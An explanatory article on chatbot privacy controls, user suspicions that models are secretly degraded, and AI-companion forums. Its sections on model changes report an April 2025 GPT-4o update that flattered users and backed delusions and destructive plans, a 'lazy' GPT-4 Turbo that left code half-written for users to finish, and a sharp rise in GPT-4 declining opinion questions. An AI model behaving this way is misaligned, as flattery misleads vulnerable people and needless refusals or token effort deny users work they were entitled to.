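A better understanding did not always make people more cautious. One man with a technical background knew that a future model might output his data to somebody else, yet he was one of the four who did not edit their prompts. Several people accepted the risk in exchange for a useful answer, and two of them said "you can't have it both ways".

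Only three participants mentioned memorisation before the interviewers did. A model that has memorised a name followed by a number may produce that number when somebody types the name. One participant thought he had seen this when he typed a classmate's name and Copilot, a programming assistant, filled in the classmate's school ID. But Copilot also reads the programmer's own files, so the number may have come from those files rather than from what the model had memorised.

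When the interviewers explained memorisation to the other 16, most remained unconcerned. Some said they had shared nothing sensitive, and some found the risk too abstract. One thought strangers who saw her data in a reply could not tell whether it was true. These reactions are not unreasonable, since the interviews did not measure how often a model repeats one user's chat to another.

The researchers also read 200 conversations from a public collection and confirmed that 106 contained personal information. One user asked for help with messages from patients and replaced every name with a placeholder. Another pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions, including the other person's name, email address and phone number. That person probably never knew their details had been shared, and had no setting they could change to prevent it.

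Users had shared the conversations in this collection through a browser extension called ShareGPT, apparently without expecting them to become public. Other developers have since used the collection to train their own models, and no ChatGPT setting could prevent that.

### Where a diagnosis can end up

Suppose Tom tells ChatGPT that he has epilepsy and asks whether he can drive. His diagnosis is now in the context of that chat and in OpenAI's logs. ChatGPT may also save it in the memory store, and if OpenAI trains on the conversation, the diagnosis may affect the weights of a future model.

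These places carry different risks. Someone who breaks into Tom's account can read the whole conversation. Someone who uses a model trained on it could learn about his epilepsy only if the model memorised and reproduced that passage. A more ordinary risk is that ChatGPT might draw on the memory store and mention epilepsy while a colleague is looking at Tom's screen.

Users often confuse these places. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students, about chatbot memory for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. They used ChatGPT's memory feature as their main example. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a product looks up stored text and adds it to the context.

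Some participants thought that memory lasted for only one conversation. This is true of the context, but someone who believes it of the whole product may reveal a secret, assuming that closing the chat erases it. Others thought the chatbot summarised what they said and kept the important points, which is roughly how saved memories work. Many admitted that they did not know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

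A fourth group confused memory with training. A stored memory belongs to one account and does not change the model's weights, although the company may separately use chats and memories to train later models. One participant wondered whether the company relabelled past chats and put them "into its model for training". People who confuse the two may think that everyone who uses the model can access a memory about their health.

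The participants protected themselves much as the Americans had, by leaving out bank details, unpublished research and home addresses. One rejected memory altogether because he wanted each task to be independent. Another opened a new chat when ChatGPT kept returning to an outdated instruction. The instruction could still come back if ChatGPT had also saved it as a memory.

### Memories that nobody asked for

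Users who think ChatGPT saves only what they tell it to save have no reason to check its list of saved memories. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) tested this belief on chat histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The files contained 7,051 memory entries from 766 of these users. For each entry, software searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found such a request for fewer than 5% of the entries.

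The other 95% were not necessarily secret or unwanted. The memory feature was on, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a notice when it saves something, though it did not always do so in Zaman and Hoque's own tests. The software could also have missed requests that were worded unusually. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the feature normally saved information without being asked.

Zaman and Hoque also had a language model look for health information. It found some in 21% of the 179,057 conversations. This share may be too high, because the model was instructed to treat any symptom or drug as the user's own unless the user said otherwise.

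Their figures for the memories conflict. 41% of the entries contained health information by one count, but 82% contained no personal health data according to the risk scores. The higher figure consists mostly of details such as age and occupation, which may have had little to do with health once ChatGPT had separated them from the original question.

Zaman and Hoque argue that chatbot memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits and keeps a disproportionate share of the riskiest details. Their examples support the first claim. One entry described a user as having a persistent dry cough, and it could remain in the profile long after the cough had gone. But about 3.6% of both the conversations and the memories fell into the two highest risk categories, so their totals do not support the second claim.

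These results apply to an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had changed the default from a list of separate entries to a general summary. Users can switch back to the list, but those who keep the default have a harder time seeing exactly what ChatGPT has stored.

### What "forget this" does

If a user mentions having epilepsy and later types "forget that I have epilepsy", the model still receives the original message, along with a request that repeats the diagnosis. ChatGPT can delete a saved memory when a user asks, but this does not remove the diagnosis from the chat where the user first mentioned it.

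OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes several controls that sound alike but do different things. The table combines them with the rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. These controls and rules apply to personal accounts, and other companies have their own rules.

| What Tom does | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
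| Opens a new chat | The old conversation leaves the context | The old chat and any memories, which ChatGPT may use again |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the diagnosis less often | The chat or file it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | The original chat, and possibly a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the chat | It disappears from his history at once and normally from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any separately saved memory or file |
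| Uses a temporary chat from the start | ChatGPT creates no memory, and OpenAI does not train on the chat | Possibly a copy for up to 30 days |
| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI stops using his chats and memories to improve its models | His chats and memories |

To remove the diagnosis from ChatGPT's memory, Tom has to delete both the saved memory and the chat it came from. If he deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may retrieve the diagnosis from his chat history. He also has to check the memory summary, his archived chats, his files and any connected apps.

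Temporary chats can draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which OpenAI may train on if the user's settings allow it.

None of these controls removes anything from the weights of a model OpenAI has already trained. To be sure of removing one person's data, a company would have to retrain the model without it, which costs too much to do for each request. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods to remove particular information from a trained model, but these have not worked reliably on large language models.

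### What British users expect

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. On average, they had tried 1.4 of eight protective measures. The most common was deleting chat history (31%), followed by removing sensitive information from prompts (27%). Only 15 people (7%) had opted out of having their data used for training.

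Few participants had opted out of having their chats used for training, partly because only 29% knew that they could. But most of those who knew had not done so either. Although 76% had already heard that companies train on chats, 74% of all participants were at most slightly concerned about it. They worried more about data leaks and about companies using their chats to judge their finances.

The researchers also showed participants a made-up settings page and asked what opting out would do. Of the participants, 54% correctly said that the company would stop using their data in future but that the model would keep what it had learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned from them, and 10% thought it would have no effect. Almost half expected deleting their chats to remove their data from the model within a few days.

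These mistakes affect when people act. Someone who thinks opting out works retroactively might share a secret today and change the setting next month, but the setting protects a chat only if the user changes it before the company trains on that chat.

Past product design may also have discouraged people from opting out. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues did their interviews in 2023, the switch that turned off training also turned off chat history, and several participants did not want to lose their old chats. Users could opt out and keep their history by filling in a separate form, but the link was in a help article that none of them found. OpenAI now has a separate setting for training, but people who learned the old rule and never checked again may still leave training on to keep their chat history.

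### The court order of 2025

One participant in the memory study could delete a memory from the screen but doubted that the company would delete it from its database. People with similar doubts about deleted chats were right for several months in 2025, after a US federal court ordered OpenAI in May to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company.

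The delete button still removed a chat from the user's history. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*, called this "purely a cosmetic change" and thought the order probably made temporary chats ineffective too. Deleting a chat was enough for people who wanted to hide it from someone who shared their computer, but it did not help those who wanted to keep it from the company, and they could not have discovered this from the button.

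OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, though it kept some that it had already set aside. Under its current rules, it can still keep deleted chats for longer than 30 days for legal or security reasons, or if it has already separated them from the user's account and removed identifying details. Deleting a chat normally shortens the time a company can read it, but users cannot rely on deletion to destroy every copy.

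### "Goodbye Meta AI"

In September 2024, hundreds of thousands of people shared a notice on Instagram that began "Goodbye Meta AI". It stated that they did not give Meta, the company that owns Instagram and Facebook, permission to use their data or photos, and warned that not posting it would count as agreement. Facebook users had copied similar notices for more than a decade.

The people who shared the notice were partly right. Meta was using public posts to train its AI models, and it did treat silence as permission. But they were wrong to think a post could withdraw that permission, as Meta said that sharing the notice did not count as a valid objection. Users in the UK and the European Union could object by filling in a form. Americans had no equivalent, though they could make their accounts private.

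Posting the notice took a few seconds, less time than finding the form, and unlike the form it showed friends that the user was doing something. Users who posted the notice instead of filling in the form got no protection from it. If they posted it publicly on Facebook, it was also the kind of text that Meta collected for training.

### Trust in add-ons

Some chatbots can pass a user's information to other services, so people also have to decide which companies to trust. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 Americans go through the steps of booking a hotel in New York with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The participants entered fake personal details, stopped before completing the booking, and drew where they thought the data went.

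For Gemini, the drawings showed four mental models:

- Four people saw the chatbot as a key player that collected their details, exchanged data with Google and completed the booking itself.
- Four saw it as a medium that only passed their details to Google, which did the real work.
- Four saw Gemini and Google as the same thing.
- Nine saw it as an agent that dealt directly with the hotel service, and left Google as a company out of the drawing.

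All 21 participants drew the agent model for ChatGPT. They showed their data going from ChatGPT to Expedia but left out OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT and receives everything they type into it.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had concerns about ChatGPT with Expedia. This surprised the researchers, because people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outside partners. They suggest that the Expedia logo made it clear where the data went, while Google's services were hard to tell apart.

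The mental models can't explain the whole difference. Of the nine people who drew the agent model for both chatbots, eight were worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Gemini also appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT gave participants a link to finish it on Expedia's website, which many already knew. An add-on from an unknown company might not have reassured them. Some participants also distrusted Google because of its history with personal data.

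A familiar logo can lead people to worry less about their data even though more companies receive it. If someone plans a trip using Expedia in ChatGPT, both OpenAI and Expedia could receive the details, and deleting the chat would not delete Expedia's copy.

### When the name is gone but the clues remain

Removing a name hides less than people expect, because a language model can often infer facts that the user never stated. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how well people can predict these inferences. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. The researchers showed 240 US adults four short comments each, all written by a language model. Each comment was supposed to reveal one of eight facts about its writer, such as age, location or occupation.

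Participants rated how likely a model was to be able to infer each of the eight facts. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with the 40% they would have got by answering at random. They did best with location, at up to 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. Only 8% of participants recognised all four facts in their comments.

They also often expected a model to infer facts that the researchers considered safe. Some of these apparent mistakes may have been reasonable. For example, one comment began "Turning 30 was chill for me", but it was supposed to reveal only that the writer drove a taxi.

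The researchers then told the participants which fact each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that fact. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's on the same task. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information, succeeded with 24% of comments when it used placeholders and 12% when it used more general words, not counting comments in which it found nothing to replace.

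Most of the failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. The taxi driver wrote that people respected him more for "driving them around". One participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still identified the job. ChatGPT's rewrite succeeded by removing the driving altogether. In another comment about a ghost in a Munich palace, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still identified the city. A participant succeeded by calling the palace a local ghost story spot, changing the monarch to a man and leaving out the word "ornate".

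The researchers compared methods across 124 rewrites. Paraphrasing, the most common method, worked in 37% of cases. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, replacing it with something more general in 67%, and making the text vaguer in 71%, though this last figure comes from only about 14 rewrites. These rates are higher than users could expect in practice because the researchers deliberately included about as many successes as failures. The gap between paraphrasing and the other methods is still large enough to be useful.

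The test may have been too strict, because a rewrite that removes a clue can still fail if the model guesses the most common answer and happens to be right. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still concluded that the writer was married, partly because people with families often are.

The same problem arises in ordinary prompts. Imagine that a teacher writes:

> I'm Laura Simmons. I teach fourth grade at the only school in Ashby, I've just come back from maternity leave, and the head wants me to run the chess club. How do I say no?

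People who know Laura's school could still identify her after she deletes her name, even though she feels safe. Ashby has only one school. If three of its teachers take fourth grade and only one has just returned from maternity leave, those details are enough to identify her. Changing "I teach fourth grade" to "I look after the fourth-graders" would make no difference, because it gives the same information.

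She could write instead, "My manager wants me to take on an extra duty, and I already have too much work. How do I say no?" This omits the town, the grade, the leave and the chess club, and the advice would be almost as good. If she wanted a lesson plan, she would have to mention the grade, but she could still leave out the school. Zhang, Yao and colleagues found a similar real conversation in which someone who seemed to be a teacher asked for a teaching plan and gave the grade, the school's name and its district.

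Rewriting protects Laura from people who see the text without her account details, such as readers of leaked chats. It does not make her anonymous to the company, because she is logged in. In the British survey, 66% of participants were not at all willing to give a chatbot their contact details during a conversation. But most chatbots require an email address to open an account, and few people had signed up under a false name or with an anonymous address.

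ChatGPT was better than the participants at removing the clues, but Laura would have to send it the original message first. This could help before she posts the text on a public forum, but it can't hide anything from OpenAI. To keep the clues from OpenAI, she would need to edit the message herself or use a model that runs on her own computer.

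## The suspicion that a model has been secretly changed

Users can't see when a company changes its model. When answers seem to get worse, many suspect the company of secretly switching to a cheaper one. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a roundup on a blog critical of AI, covers one week of such complaints on Reddit in August 2026. Users wrote that Perplexity had "gotten lazy", that some providers had "nerfed" (weakened) DeepSeek, and that Claude had turned terse.

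Chinese users call this *jiangzhi*, or lowered intelligence. According to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, praise for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave way to complaints of *jiangzhi* within days of its release in September 2026. Many users believed OpenAI was sending Chinese-language conversations to weaker models.

People who suspect a change often rerun a favourite test prompt or compare notes on forums. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread about OpenAI's programming agent, one user wrote of being "glad I'm not the only one who is experiencing this". Others switch to a competitor or go back to an older model, as did some Reddit users described in The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026).

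Some users build public tests. A few run the same tasks on a schedule and publish the scores, so that everyone can see when they drop. The Chinese article recommends a web page designed to identify the model behind a chat. The user gives GPT-6 Astra three tasks that involve random numbers and pastes the answers into the page. Language models pick some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models, so the answers are a clue to which model wrote them.

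### GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined. OpenAI denied a rumour that it had weakened the model to save on computing costs. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions. The table shows some of GPT-4's results from the paper's revised version.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
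|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing programs that pass tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs without the text around the code | 52% | 70% |
| US medical exam questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions using Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions the model agreed to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

On questions about prime numbers, the June version did not follow an instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four, only enough for a yes or no. Its programs failed mostly because the testing site rejected the marks it put around them to format code in a chat window. With the marks removed, the June programs passed more often than the March ones.

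The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, so both seemed to be guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had become less capable. A model gets its capabilities mainly from the long first stage of training, and companies then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper training.

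Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still did much better. The choice of numbers probably explains part of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites. Many of those are even or end in 5, so the March version could identify them as composite without much calculation.

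Users may not care whether a model has lost a capability or stopped showing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can ruin a prompt that took weeks to perfect. But the study did not support the rumour about saving money. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

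### The holiday hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It would write part of a program and tell them to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied in early December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness was not intentional. Some users then proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

ChatGPT's replies could change with the season even when its weights don't, because its standing instructions include the date. A developer, Rob Lynch, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with a date in December. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average. A researcher, Ian Arawjo, repeated the test with fewer replies and found no significant difference, though a smaller test can easily miss a gap of 5%.

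Even if the effect was real, a 5% shorter reply is a much smaller problem than a half-finished program. In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would reduce "laziness". The users had evidently noticed a real problem, but nobody established that the holidays had caused it.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. Many people guessed that OpenAI had tuned the model to keep them talking.

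OpenAI reacted within days, changing ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version on Monday. In a detailed account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the reward signal that held sycophancy in check. The users' guess was partly right, since the model had learned to please them, but OpenAI described this as an accident.

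Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway, because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

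### Faults in Claude and Codex

In August 2025, Claude's users began complaining that its answers had gotten worse. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) described "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Many users suspected Anthropic of lowering the quality when its servers were busy.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied that the model had been secretly changed and attributed the problems users noticed to three bugs in the systems that run it. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software for Google's chips, sometimes excluded the most probable token when the system chose the next one.

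The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to Winsome Marketing, but a change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this to a peak of 16%. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, got at least one bad response. Some got many in a row while others got none, so accurate reports on a forum could contradict each other.

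This bug began on 5 August, six weeks before the full explanation on 17 September. Willison (2025) quotes a notice from early September in which Anthropic gave dates for two bugs.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report of 31 October, found no single large fault, only smaller ones and gradual shifts in behaviour. But the investigation missed at least one bug, so users can be right even when a company looks for a fault and finds nothing large. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing a fault to a security feature that OpenAI had released on 1 October. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with instructions for reproducing it, and a fix followed the next day.

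### Messages sent to another model

ChatGPT users had distrusted automatic routing since GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a router, a program that chooses a model for each question. Some suspected that OpenAI used it to save money by sending questions to cheaper models. OpenAI said at the time that it had fixed faults in the router, according to Fortune (2025).

In September, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies did not sound like it, which upset people who treated it as a companion. On 27 September, a user published technical data showing that a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" had written some of the replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day. He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had mentioned such routing for people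 in acute distress in a blog post on 2 September, but the chat window showed no sign of a switch.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), a user called Lex examined 48 exchanges to find out what triggered the router. The chosen model answered "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", where "Nexus" was the user's name for the chatbot. Lex concluded that OpenAI was policing users' relationships with the chatbot and called the evidence irrefutable.

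The data show that the model was switched, because they record which model replied. They are much weaker evidence of why. The two messages differ in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in a conversation. To separate these causes, Lex would have had to add the praise and the name one at a time and repeat each version. Even then, the results would have shown what triggered the router but not OpenAI's motive.

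OpenAI later added a note under some rerouted replies. The Decoder also reports that users can now see which model wrote an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

### Two cases from 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again reported forgetfulness, inconsistent answers and changes to unrelated files. Two popular theories were that Anthropic had secretly quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save computing power, and that it was sending requests to a cheaper model (trend-reader.pages.dev, 2026).

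Both theories were wrong, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April. The company traced the problem to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It restored the higher setting on 7 April.
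- On 26 March it released a feature that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned after a break of more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction limiting final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Later tests linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

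Anthropic had explained the first of these changes in a message inside Claude Code, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. The bug was harder to find, partly because two unrelated experiments masked it when staff tried to reproduce it. Anthropic published a full explanation seven weeks after the first change.

Meanwhile, users had been running their own tests. A post about a "canary test", meant to warn of a decline, had 682,000 views, according to longform.social. It appeared on 10 April, three days after Anthropic had restored the higher effort setting and on the day it fixed the bug. The three changes did not affect the developer interface, so a public tracker that tested Claude through it would have detected no problem, and the tracker's readers might have concluded that Claude Code's users were imagining things.

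The second case came in June, when Anthropic really was weakening some answers without telling users. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the company had built hidden limits into its new model that made it answer requests about developing advanced AI less effectively. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Less than two months earlier, in its report on Claude Code, the company had written that it never intentionally degraded its models.

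Users learned about the limits from a paragraph in a 319-page document that Anthropic published with the model, not from the quality of the answers. Researchers accused the company of secret sabotage, and a day after the release it apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden them because people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so visible ones take longer to build. It said hidden ones could also be aimed more narrowly and would block fewer harmless requests. After the reversal, users would see a notice whenever Claude Fable 5 passed a request to an older model.

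### Decline where there is none

Even if no company ever changed a model, many users would still see one appear to get worse. Suppose a model's failure rate stays at 20%, and a million people each ask it ten questions a week. In any given week they see two failures on average, but about 33,000 of them see five or more by chance. Over a year, 82% will have at least one week that bad.

Chance can also produce what looks like a decline. Suppose a million people use an unchanged model that fails on one question in five. About 107,000 of them will see no failures in their first ten questions, and many will be impressed. In their next ten questions they will see two failures on average, and nine in ten of them will see at least one. Other people start with bad luck and then see the model improve, but some of them give up before that happens. Those who stay are less likely to post about an ordinary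 week than people who feel cheated are to post a complaint, so a forum fills with reports of decline.

People also bring harder tasks to a chatbot as they come to trust it. A programmer's chatbot might fail on 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a tenth of her requests to half, the overall failure rate rises from 13% to 25%, even though the model hasn't changed.

People also notice more flaws once the novelty wears off, which Willison (2023) thought was the most likely reason for the complaints about GPT-4. He also criticised OpenAI for its lack of release notes, which left users with little evidence besides their impressions.

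Companies also have trouble telling a real decline from chance. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback.

### Detecting a change and explaining it

Rerunning a favourite prompt once reveals very little about whether a model has changed. To detect a rise in failure rate from 20% to 50%, a user would need about 40 runs from before the suspected change and 40 from after it. A smaller change would take far more. Few people save any earlier runs, so they compare today's answer with their memory of a better one.

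Chen and colleagues show how to allow for chance. They found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions changed between March and June. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so the change between versions was much larger than chance could explain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes also stating the smallest change that a test can detect, which earlier studies of changing models did not do.

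Finding the cause of a drop in quality requires different evidence, because a server fault, a new instruction and a cheaper model can look the same from outside. The random-number page for GPT-6 Astra might reveal that another model had answered, but it could not detect a lower effort setting or a bug that deletes old reasoning. A router that chooses a model for each message could also send the number test to one model and the user's real question to another. Some users felt that OpenAI's update of 15 September 2026 helped, but their impression did not show whether they had been sent to a weaker model.

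Users could test their suspicions more easily if companies kept old versions available under fixed, dated names. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison only because OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side. Someone with access to both could send each the same prompts, have a friend hide which version wrote each reply, and pick the better reply. This test doesn't work with some model names, because the company can point them at a new version without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed within two months.

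The Claude Code users needed to know the effort setting and the dates when Anthropic had changed the instructions and the software. A version name would not have been enough, because the model itself had not changed. With a public list of those dates, they could have checked whether their trouble began on 4 March or 26 March. Anyone who suspected the effort setting could then have raised it and rerun the same task.

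No list would have included the bugs of August 2025, because Anthropic did not yet know about them. For faults like these, the most useful habit is to save the prompt, the reply, the date and the software version, and report an example that others can reproduce. Anthropic credited users who did this with helping it find the Claude Code problems. Three months of general complaints had failed to get the Codex fault fixed, but johnzfitch got it fixed in a day with this kind of report.

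## Rules made by communities of AI companion users

When a company changes a chatbot's model, people who treat the chatbot as a friend or partner can lose a companion as well as a familiar tool. Some of them have formed online communities where they share ways to keep their companions the same and set rules about how members may talk about companions.

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is the main Reddit forum for people in relationships with AI companions of any kind, girlfriends included. It had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed 1,506 of its top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Software grouped the posts by meaning, a language model suggested a title for each group, and the researchers checked the results. The six groups were pictures of couples (20% of posts), relationships with ChatGPT in particular (18%), romance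 (17%), coping with model updates and loss (17%), introductions of partners (16%) and mutual support (12%).

About 10% of the posts described a relationship that began by accident, often while the person was using a chatbot for work, and 6.5% described one the person had sought. ChatGPT was the companion in 37% of posts. Character.AI and Replika, two apps made for role-play and companionship, each appeared in fewer than 3%, though their users also have their own forums.

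A language model labeled 25% of the posts as describing a clear benefit to the person's life, 3% as describing a clear harm, and 9.5% as mentioning emotional dependency. These figures probably make the relationships look better than they are. The posts were among the most popular in a forum that exists to support its members, and people who had given up on their companions had little reason to stay and write. The model's labels also agreed only moderately with those of a second language model.

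### What the rules protect

The moderators ban discussion of whether AI is sentient or conscious because, they say, it "tends to derail what the community is about". The rule mainly prevents arguments between members who talk about their companions as independent beings and those who talk about them as a story they enjoy. These members can support each other only if nobody has to settle who is right.

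The ban also lets members avoid discussing whether their companions are conscious. Either answer is awkward for the relationship, because a companion that isn't conscious doesn't really love them, and one that is may not be free to refuse. Some members already worry about the companion's freedom to refuse, including one who wrote of loving a companion but not wanting to "force it" into a relationship.

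But the rule stops the argument without changing what people believe. The language model classified 42% of posts as treating the companion as largely human, and only 2% as keeping a clear distinction between AI and person. One member described a companion that had to choose, in every conversation, between being Claude and being "my husband who is AI". The ban prevents other members from either encouraging such beliefs or questioning them.

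The forum requires posts to be at least 95% human-written, except in threads set aside for AI text. Without this rule, members could have their companions write posts and answer other people's, and somebody who came to meet people might end up talking to more chatbots. Finding a community was the most common reason members gave for joining, and the rule protects their contact with one another. Moderators can hardly measure the percentage, so the rule probably works more as a statement of what they expect.

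The forum admits only adults and bans AI characters depicted as minors. The age limit protects younger users from sexual material, as far as moderators can enforce it on a site where people use pseudonyms. The ban on child characters also protects the group, since sexual posts about them could get it shut down.

Other rules require content warnings, forbid political discussion, and tell members to report a hostile post instead of replying to it. Members have reason to want this protection. One got a message asking whether they were "mentally insane" for wanting to marry a robot. But rules that keep out ridicule may also reduce useful criticism. Only 1.9% of the posts warned others about risks, while 28.5% sought validation. The study did not compare the forum with one that had different rules, so it does not show whether the rules caused this difference.

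### Losing a companion to an update

Users' rules cannot stop the company that runs a companion from changing it. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a case study in which users felt betrayed and likened the change to their companion's death.

Lai also describes research by Jaime Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Users' responses depended on their folk theory of what the companion was. Those who thought of it as a personality that could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app mourned it as dead.

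The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most vocal users cared about.

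*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of the complaint that newer models are colder, suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than as a rational judgement of what the models can do. Lai's figures only partly fit this reading. One user in the sample ran a creative business with GPT-4o's help and lost the model without notice, which is a practical complaint. Others objected mainly to having no choice.

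OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In a notice two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is hard to interpret because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studies 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu concludes that a newer version may replace an older one technically without replacing it for users.

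### What a saved personality can restore

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have developed several ways to preserve a companion when the model is updated. They save important conversations as PDFs and build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own stored instructions. Some tell the new model the story of the relationship from the beginning. One popular method is to have the companion describe its own style, save the description as its "voice DNA", and paste it into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the companion starts to sound different.

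All of these methods put text into the context, so they can restore facts and some of the style. Suppose Nina's companion, Leo, calls her "captain", writes in short sentences and teases her about burnt toast. If she saves this in a file, a new model can read it and do the same. But the file does not contain the old model's weights. If Nina writes that her father is ill and the file doesn't cover such news, the new model's weights determine whether Leo answers with a question, a joke or a list of advice. This may be why a companion can seem unfamiliar even when it has access to every shared memory.

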